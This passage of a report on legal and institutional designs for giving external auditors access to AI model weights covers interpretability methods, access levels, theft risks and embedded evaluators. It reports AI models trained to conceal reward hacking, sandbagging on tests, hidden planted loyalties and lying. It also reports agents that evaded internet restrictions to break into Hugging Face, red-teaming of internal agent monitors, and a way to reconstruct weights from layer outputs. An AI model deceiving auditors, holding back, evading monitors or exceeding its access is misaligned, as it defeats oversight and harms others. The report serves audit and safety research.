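# Legal and institutional designs for giving external auditors access to AI model weights

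## What weight-level access is and what stands in its way

In an external audit of an AI model, people outside the company that built it test the model or check the company's claims about it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers, and customers use them by sending text and reading the replies. Auditors often get little more access than customers do, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

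Some questions about a model are hard to settle from the text it produces. For example, a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested, but never write this anywhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which showed signs of test awareness far more often in its internal computations than in its written reasoning. To examine a model's internal computations, an auditor has to run computations on its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. A thief would also want the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

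### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In its simplest form a layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list coming in, W is a table of weights, b is a further list of weights, f is a simple fixed function and h is the list going out. W and b stay the same for every user and every prompt. The numbers in h are activations. They are different for each input, and they vanish afterwards unless somebody records them. From the last layer's activations the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one.

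The gradient of a score, such as the probability that a model answers a dangerous question, is a list of slopes. Each slope gives how fast the score would rise or fall with a small change in one weight or one number of the input. Developers train models by following gradients with respect to the weights. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which works better than guessing at prompts. The search is harder with text because text comes in discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that auditors can get round this by perturbing the model's activations instead, since those vary smoothly.

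Interpretability is the study of what these internal computations represent and do. Much of it starts from the observation, for which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence, that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations. To look for such a direction, an auditor trains a probe. The auditor collects texts that do and do not involve the concept (say, true and false statements), runs them all through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Then a small classifier learns a direction w and an offset c so that

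p = σ(w · h + c)

comes out near 1 for the first kind of text and near 0 for the other, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on texts it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the concept.

Casper and colleagues show how such a test could support a reassuring conclusion. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With access only to text, the auditor can collect example conversations and fail to find pandering in them. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations, because the model would then have nothing to pander to. Recovering the user's politics is weaker evidence that the model does pander, because a classifier may pick up information that the model never uses, a limitation that *Mechanistic Interpretability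 for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses.

To find out whether the model uses it, the auditor has to change something and see what happens. One way is steering, which replaces h with h + αv, where v is the direction for a concept and α sets the strength of the push. *AuditBench* (2026), a study of auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, gave an AI agent a tool that returned a normal answer and a steered answer to each prompt. The steering directions came from pairs of texts that shared a prompt but had different openings to the model's reply, one of them bland. Each model needed its own direction, because the same texts produce different activations when the weights differ. An auditor therefore cannot prepare a steering vector on a freely available model and expect it to fit the one under audit.

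Auditors can use sparse autoencoders without knowing in advance which concept to look for, as they must with probes and steering. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn, without labels, to represent each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Training one requires a large volume of activations, and researchers have done it for models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

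The auditor can also fine-tune a test copy, which means training it a little further on new examples. Developers suppress harmful abilities by training models to refuse, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid that training almost entirely. If so little further training restores an ability, the model probably had it all along.

### Levels of access

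Each of these techniques needs something from the company that the customer's interface does not usually provide. From least to most:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts in, replies out | Test questions, hand-written attacks |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | Measuring how likely a rare answer is without sampling thousands of replies |
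| Activations | The numbers inside the model for a given input; steering also requires permission to change them | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering |
| Gradients and fine-tuning | Slopes of any chosen score, and a test copy to train further | Guided search for failures, recovery of suppressed abilities |
| Full weights | A copy of the weights | All of the above on the auditor's own machines, out of the company's sight |

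Even the first row covers a wide range of access. Charnock and colleagues include in it the raw reasoning a model writes before its answer, versions of the model without harmlessness training, and the option to switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies. An auditor with all of these sees much more than a customer does but still has no access to the model's activations.

The literature usually groups the levels of access under three labels, but definitions vary. Black-box access is text only, grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for fine-tuning with an objective that the auditor designs. Casper and colleagues put all fine-tuning above grey-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*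 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI with funding from Google, also includes training data and development documents in white-box access. A contract that specifies only "white-box access" therefore invites a dispute. It is safer to name the operations: reading and writing activations at any layer, computing gradients, and fine-tuning a copy. Hurel and colleagues also separate read access from write access to a model's internals. This distinction is useful because an auditor who can alter a model could also tamper with it, which is a reason to confine alterations to a test copy that no customer will use.

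### Documents, data and people

An auditor may also need access to information that isn't in the model, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. One reason they give is that developers work out the code and settings for fine-tuning a large model over weeks or months of testing, and an auditor who doesn't have them wastes most of the audit rediscovering them.

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four groups (training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures) and grade each by how much the company discloses. For training data, at the lowest level, the company lists the topics it excluded. At a higher level, it estimates how much hazardous material its filters missed. At the highest level, the auditor can run controlled queries on the dataset. For internal test results, disclosure ranges from unsupported assertions to full reports and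 transcripts.

For an audit of the whole company, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds governance records, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. OpenAI has already promised similar access for its November 2026 assessments, in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026): source code, training data, saved versions of models from different points in training, and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

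### Access without custody

Weight-level access here means the ability to run computations on a model's weights, activations and gradients and to modify a test copy. It does not require custody, which is possession of a copy of the weights. The auditor can send a program to a machine that the company controls, where it runs on the weights and returns only the results. Everything in the table except its last row can be done this way. Most of what follows about secure auditing depends on the distinction between access and custody.

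*Structured access* (2022) described the dangers of giving users a local copy of a model, which they can fine-tune for a new purpose or strip of its safety features by editing the code. Casper and colleagues then coined the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement in which auditors can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. They compared it with unrestricted access and found that it allowed all ten techniques they considered, from simple test questions to interpretability and fine-tuning, and that only copying the parameters required unrestricted access.

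Meta's LLaMA is the standard example of the risk of letting outsiders hold copies of model weights. In February 2023, Meta distributed the language model to researchers it had approved, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class the episode as accidental exposure. Meta's vetting of the recipients did not protect the files once they were on other people's machines.

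Even without the weight file, an auditor can sometimes work out the weights from the results of computations. Suppose an interface shows the auditor both x and the product Wx for the layer described above. If x has n entries, then n sufficiently different inputs yield enough equations to solve for every number in W. In a large model n is in the thousands or tens of thousands, so an automated script could collect the data quickly. Casper and colleagues warn about exposing products like Wx. They also note that handing over a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, so a blanket rule against sharing weights would forbid some safe requests and permit some dangerous ones. They conclude that developers need a way to object to particular requests, and that somebody has to rule on the objections.

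Engineers are working on ways to limit the information that leaves the system during an audit. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that would give the auditor analytical signals but not raw parameters, with controls on everything that leaves. The protected hardware it relies on is ready for production, according to the paper, but the interface itself still has to be built and tested.

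### Theft, trade secrets and dependence

Even companies with nothing to hide have reasons to refuse auditors access to their weights. The most serious is that nobody can recall a stolen copy. When a user tricks a model with a clever prompt, the model itself is unchanged, and the developer can suspend the account or patch the filter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief with the weights can strip out the safeguards and redistribute the result at scale. The thief also gets the model's capabilities without doing the research behind them. If a foreign state steals the weights, the developer's country may lose years of advantage. Every auditor with access adds a laptop, a set of credentials and a person whom an intelligence service could approach.

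The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. (LLaMA leaked from copies that Meta had given out.) But a competent thief would not announce a theft, and the report warns that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers. The case for caution rests on how bad and how permanent a single theft would be. This is mainly an argument against giving auditors custody of the weights. It applies to access without custody only to the extent that the weights could leak through outputs or compromised accounts.

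Trade secrets are a separate problem because a competitor can profit from them without having the weights. Hurel and colleagues distinguish model theft from "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about the training methods, data and techniques to build a similar model. Even output probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions. The best auditors will be people who have seen inside several AI companies, and Charnock and colleagues point out that such people could unintentionally carry know-how from one client to the next. This kind of leak is harder to stop, because an auditor who can't copy files from a secure machine will still remember a conversation about how the company filters its data.

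Casper and colleagues reasonably reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers. This shows that companies already tolerate leaks of know-how, but not that they should accept more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for the evaluation group METR, still lists compute and training information as too sensitive to publish.

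The remaining concern, which should worry the public at least as much as the company, is that the auditor may depend on the company it audits or on that company's rival. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts, mostly out of public view, and have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. An auditor that publishes harsh findings may lose the next contract and the access that makes its expertise worth paying for. The problem is worse for deep access, because only the developer can supply it.

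Goodfire, an interpretability startup, illustrates how an evaluator can have ties to competing AI companies. Anthropic is one of its investors. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 and considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess the company's models from within. These ties don't show that Goodfire's findings are skewed, but a sceptical reader could suspect it of going easy on a possible buyer or being hard on its investor's competitor, and the findings alone could not settle the matter. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate would not cover an AI company's stake in its rival's evaluator.

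### What a designer has to decide

Measures against one of these concerns can aggravate another. Bringing auditors onto the company's premises protects the weights, for instance, and leaves the auditors reliant on the company for their desks, computing power and contacts. So the choices need making together, though they have a natural order:

1. How much access does the audit need? The claim under test should set the level, since each further level exposes more.
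2. What obliges the company to give that access? A contract binds only a company that chose to sign it, while a law may require less than the audit needs.
3. Who vets the auditors, and who rules when the company objects to a request?
4. Where does the work take place, and what may leave the room or the server?
5. What may the auditor publish, and what may the company strike out first?
6. Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

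## How much access an audit needs

The case for weight-level access rests mostly on claims about things a model's outputs may never show, such as an ability the model has but doesn't use, or an unintended aim it picked up in training. Auditors can check claims that concern only outputs without seeing the weights. If a bank says that its model approves men and women for loans at the same rate, an auditor can submit enough applications and compare the approval rates.

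### The argument against black-box audits

In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who call this claim unsubstantiated, published the standard case for the opposing view in 2024.

With a finite number of queries, an auditor can show that a model has a failure but cannot rule out failures without further assumptions about the model. Nobody can try every prompt, so the auditor picks the ones that look relevant, and the results depend on that choice. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation often fails to match the computation that produced the answer.

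A search guided by gradients finds prompts that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be unlikely to try. An auditor who understood a model's computations could also predict its behaviour on whole classes of input, and so gain evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody could yet analyse a large model that thoroughly, and that hand-written prompts are among the most effective attacks on language models. Their paper shows that more access permits more techniques, but doesn't measure how much more auditors find with them.

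### Anthropic's auditing game

A game that Anthropic ran in 2025 gave early evidence of how access affects an audit. Researchers trained a language model to reward hack (exploit flaws in the scoring that guides its training) and then to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective looked for it, and three found it (*AuditBench*). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an interface (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

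This may support weight-level access, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, because auditors received them together. The data may explain much of the result. The game instilled a behaviour by training the model on documents that describe it, a method *AuditBench* borrowed, and an auditor who can search the training data can read those documents. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found something similar in open models trained to favour one politician. Fixed black-box tests caught nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician, while a check of the training data picked out the planted examples.

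The game also involved only one model and one team without deep access, and the players cannot repeat it now that they know the answer. It is decent evidence that access through an interface alone can be too little, but weak evidence that access to the weights would solve the problem. Designers of audit access should treat training data as a separate request, because for some questions an auditor might learn more from a supervised search of the data than from the weights.

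### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, measured the effect of access separately from the effects of data and computing power. Their simulated auditor is a small neural network, called a probe, that receives whatever an auditor with a given level of access would see and learns to predict the fact the audit is meant to establish. They varied how far into the model the probe's access went, how many queries it had, and how many trainable numbers (parameters) the probe contained, as a stand-in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

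| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Data | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Same as above | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | Reply text, word probabilities, then six hidden layers | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

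Auditors gained access to the hidden layers in order, starting with those nearest the output. Combinations that gave equally good audits form a curve across this grid. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another, but where it runs parallel to an axis, adding more of that axis's resource doesn't improve the audit.

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average for another. A larger probe reduced the error in estimating this gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, since the gap is calculated from the model's outputs and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

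In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips but looks about as confident as the real one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Probes given only the predictions stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input and plausibly retains information about it that later layers have lost. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data hardly helped.

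The third task used transcripts in which a language model, instructed either to be truthful or to deceive, judged whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access mattered most in this task, and nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

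The averages hide large differences between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Deeper layers also kept improving the results on Mistral after they had stopped helping on the other models. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore have given auditors too little access to Mistral.

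Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on other types of lie, such as a model denying that it knows an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar type to an average of 0.67 on the new ones. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in one setting, where pressure leads a model to choose an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. When the probes had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts made their performance on the new types slightly worse on average. Extra access also made it worse for some types. The probes had probably learned to recognise when a model had been told to lie, rather than lying in general.

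### What small classifiers and probes leave open

The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers as input, and their layer sizes imply 865 weights each, so the error figures shouldn't be extrapolated to a frontier model. The reasoning behind the figures applies more readily, because an auditor can estimate an average from outputs at any scale, and a developer has more to fake when the auditor asks for activations as well as answers.

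To train the probes, Goyal and colleagues also needed either more than a thousand models with known fairness gaps or a large set of replies already labelled as lies or honest answers. A frontier auditor has only one model, and has no labels for the behaviour that matters most, such as deception nobody asked for. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 suggests how much worse probes can do when the labels come from the wrong sort of case.

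In other respects the experiments may understate what auditors can do. The probes worked from a fixed set of questions, whereas a human tester chooses each question based on the last answer. Goyal and colleagues also describe their scores as a lower bound, because they tried only certain probe designs and another method might do better with the same resources. Their contour plots, however, overstate performance, because each point shows the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data.

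The diminishing returns apply only to activations from further layers, once the auditor has one layer. The grid doesn't include gradients, fine-tuning or training data, so it gives no reason to think that those would add little.

### Whether interpretability tools beat careful prompting

Since 2025, several groups have planted a secret in a model and compared how well an auditor finds it with and without access to the model's internals. The results raise doubts about the case for white-box access.

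*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor guessed the secret more often with white-box tools than from the conversation alone. But the best technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a related technique, having the model write the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. One reason white-box tools did worse is that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, in which case its activations don't contain the secret.

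*AuditBench* compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, which had 14 hidden behaviours between them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set and finished each run with ten guesses. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI wrote many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by nearly four points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

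The agent sometimes failed to use evidence that the tools found, and the tools sometimes misled it. For instance, steering models towards honesty made them falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3% as it pursued those leads. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better investigator might make better use of the same tool results.

Even where black-box methods did better, the auditor needed more access than customers get through a chat window. The auditor had to control all the text the model reads, including the chat formatting and the start of the model's own reply. A company can allow this without revealing the model's activations, so it is one of the easiest kinds of access to grant.

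Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, worked out when a white-box tool can help at all. Suppose the auditor wants to predict the model's answer Y to a new input X. The auditor already has a set D of queries and replies, and perhaps the model's own explanation V of what it is doing. Let W be the output of an interpretability tool, and let Acc be the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the information in brackets. Then

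0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W tells the auditor about Y beyond what D, V and X already do. If the model explains itself truthfully and fully, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. The room for improvement grows as the model's text becomes less informative.

One set of experiments tested auditing tools on 720 fine-tuned copies of a small model, each with a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions from up to four of ten facts. Some copies explained their rule truthfully, some falsely, and some not at all. When the explanations were true, prompting matched or beat every white-box tool. When they were false or absent, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (which maps the paths by which a model reaches its output) gave no reliable benefit. In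 separate experiments, *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models mentioned a planted bias in their written reasoning and how well black-box audits found it.

The case for deep access is strongest when nothing in a model's text reveals the behavior auditors are looking for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise that came close to this. A team had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or scoring below their true ability on a test. Using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception, the team got one of the five right, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was one of the two sandbaggers. The probes had flagged that model, but they also flagged harmless ones, and the team didn't trust them. Once it was allowed to fine-tune the models, the team got two of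 the five right.

Fine-tuning was still a poor way to detect sandbagging, but it was useful for measuring capability. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that task. It was a poor detector because it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging. An auditor can therefore find out how capable a model is by fine-tuning a copy, without determining whether the model was holding back.

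All these experiments used planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's benefit on such models may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The experiments could overstate or understate the value of white-box tools. Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which helps these tools. Cywiński and colleagues found them unrealistically effective on one model until they mixed unrelated conversations into its training. But a more capable model might not reveal its secret when an auditor prefills its reply, and black-box methods would then lose their advantage. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, internal signs of test awareness seldom appeared in the written reasoning, which shows that a gap between text and internals can arise without anyone planting it.

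An auditor who asks for activations or gradients should be ready to show what they reveal that black-box tests with the same budget would not. If a company refuses, arguing that black-box tests work just as well, it should have to show that the text its model produces is informative.

### Ready-made access levels

Charnock and colleagues offer a standard scale for such negotiations, with three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which might suit a step-change in capability, a release decision that depends on the audit, or a case where privacy-preserving tools make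 deep access safer.

Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret a vague rule in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, that companies should give external evaluators "appropriate" access. This may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. The mapping is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

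The AL scale bases access on how risky the model is, but the experiments suggest that the question the auditor is trying to answer matters at least as much. A fairness audit of a very dangerous model may need little more than a large allowance of queries. A minor update could contain a planted loyalty that only the training data would reveal, but an auditor at AL1 gets minimal information. The levels work as shorthand for how open a company is overall, but an agreement should set the access for each question.

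Time is also part of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest external assessments exceed 20 business days. In the sandbagging game, the team had the access it needed to fine-tune the second sandbagger on the one kind of task where it was underperforming, but used up its 80 person-hours for the fine-tuning phase before trying. According to Taylor and colleagues, a later check showed a jump of about 35 percentage points on that kind of task, which would probably have revealed the sandbagging.

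### Open models as substitutes

Most of the experiments above used openly released models, which anyone can download, inspect and modify. If research on these models revealed enough about closed ones, companies could keep their weights private.

Auditors without access to a closed model's weights can partly make up for it by developing attacks on an open model and trying them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had found using an open model's gradients. A successful attack of this kind proves that the closed model has the flaw, but the auditor learns little from a failed one, since the closed model may have a different weakness that only its own gradients would expose.

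Measurements carry over less well from one model to another. The value of access for lie detection more than doubled between Gemma and Mistral. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had instilled the behaviour and trained the model to hide it, even though all the models in the main comparison began as Llama 3.3 70B. The success rate for a closed model from another company, with training that outsiders know little about, could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

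Some questions are about one particular model. A regulator can't learn from work on Llama whether a company's unreleased model has picked up a hidden aim. Open models are better suited to preparation. Auditors can use them to build and debug their tools and to learn how often the tools raise false alarms. Casper and colleagues mention a proposal to also give auditors a mock version of the closed model, on which they would develop their tests before submitting them to run on the real one. Either way, auditors would spend less of their limited time with the real weights on debugging.

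### Matching questions to access

For each question, the table lists the minimum access that makes an answer possible, though often not certain. "Full control of the prompt" means the auditor can write any part of the model's input, including the start of its reply. None of the questions requires the auditor to hold a copy of the weights.

| Question | Least access that could answer it | Reason |
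|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Text only, with many queries | The answer is a fact about outputs, and deeper access barely reduced the error |
| Can someone get the model to produce a given kind of harmful output? | Text only, with full control of the prompt | One working example proves it; failure to find one proves little |
| Does the model have an unintended behaviour that it doesn't admit to? | Text only, with full control of the prompt; add activations, gradients and training data if the text is uninformative | Prompting won most tests, but depends on the model giving something away |
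| Is the company returning the model's real responses? | Raw scores, and preferably activations from early and late layers | Predictions alone did no better than guessing |
| Is a particular reply a lie? | Activations from one layer near the output | Further layers added little for most models; probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| How capable is the model if it may be underperforming? | Fine-tuning of a test copy | One demonstration restored full performance in the sandbagging game |
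| Is the model underperforming on purpose? | Fine-tuning and activations, with no reliable method yet | Both raised false alarms on innocent models |
| Did someone plant a loyalty or bias during training? | Training data | Black-box tests missed a narrow loyalty that a check of the data caught |
| Is the model free of a given kind of failure? | Activations and gradients, for stronger evidence only | A finite number of queries cannot rule a failure out, and nobody can yet fully analyse a large model |

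## Access by agreement with the company

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators the kind of access that their companies' employees have. The promises were voluntary, so evaluators have received whatever access they could negotiate. By late November a team of six had broad access at Anthropic, and four organisations had narrower agreements with OpenAI. These five arrangements mostly cover documents, transcripts, conversations and the use of unreleased models, and only one explicitly covers a model's internals.

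### The September pledges

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the first promise, in an essay about controlling the pace of AI development. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, external auditors who work inside the company. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

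OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, also promising "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft then expressed general support for embedding evaluators.

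The phrase "employee-like" is imprecise because a company's employees don't all have the same access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the research centre GovAI, defines it more fully, using as a benchmark the employees who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers (who work on making models behave as intended). Whether this includes weight-level access still depends on what those employees are allowed to do.

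The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for their credibility. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A week later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

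### From testing models to working inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, but they usually connected to the model remotely and could see little of how the company used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst harms could happen then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

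For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The report assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes.

In March METR also placed one employee at Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring in a similar exercise, and METR again reported new vulnerabilities. When the testing began,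 OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It has since said it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

These exercises are good evidence that a few outsiders can quickly find real faults when a company gives them access. However, the faults were in the software around the models, and looking for them did not require access to any model's weights.

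### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much narrow access terms can limit an external investigation. During internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

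Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had far more material than they could read in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The ban on querying the model was probably the most damaging of these limits. Records of an incident show what the agents did and what reasoning they wrote down. To find out why they did it, an investigator would want to put the model back in the same situation and change one thing at a time. For example, the investigator could test whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if their instructions had explicitly forbidden it, or if they thought somebody was watching. An investigator who can only read the records has to guess the answers, and without direct access to infrastructure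 data, would also struggle to check whether the records are complete.

None of this required access to weights or activations. Permission to run prompts on the model, one of the lowest levels of access, would have made the investigation much more informative. METR published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, covering the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how to share the findings. A crisis is a bad time to negotiate access. One advantage of an embedded team is that it has agreed terms and knows the company's systems before anything goes wrong.

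### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team. This access is close to the benchmark that the GovAI paper proposes. Amodei pledged ongoing access, whereas OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last for months or weeks.

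The first results appeared three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other unpublished data for a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

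An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still publicly disagree with it on an important question. METR's disagreement with Anthropic was fairly mild, since METR accepted the main conclusion about risk. Readers have to take much of the analysis on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

It is unclear whether the six can run computations on weights or record activations. The first assessment doesn't help settle this, because it concerned the pace of the company's research, which is easier to learn about from records and staff than from a model's internals. If METR later wanted to test whether a model had a hidden aim, whether it could use these methods would depend on what Anthropic's risk-assessment team can do. Auditors who want weight-level access should get it in writing, even when the company has promised to treat them like employees.

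Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

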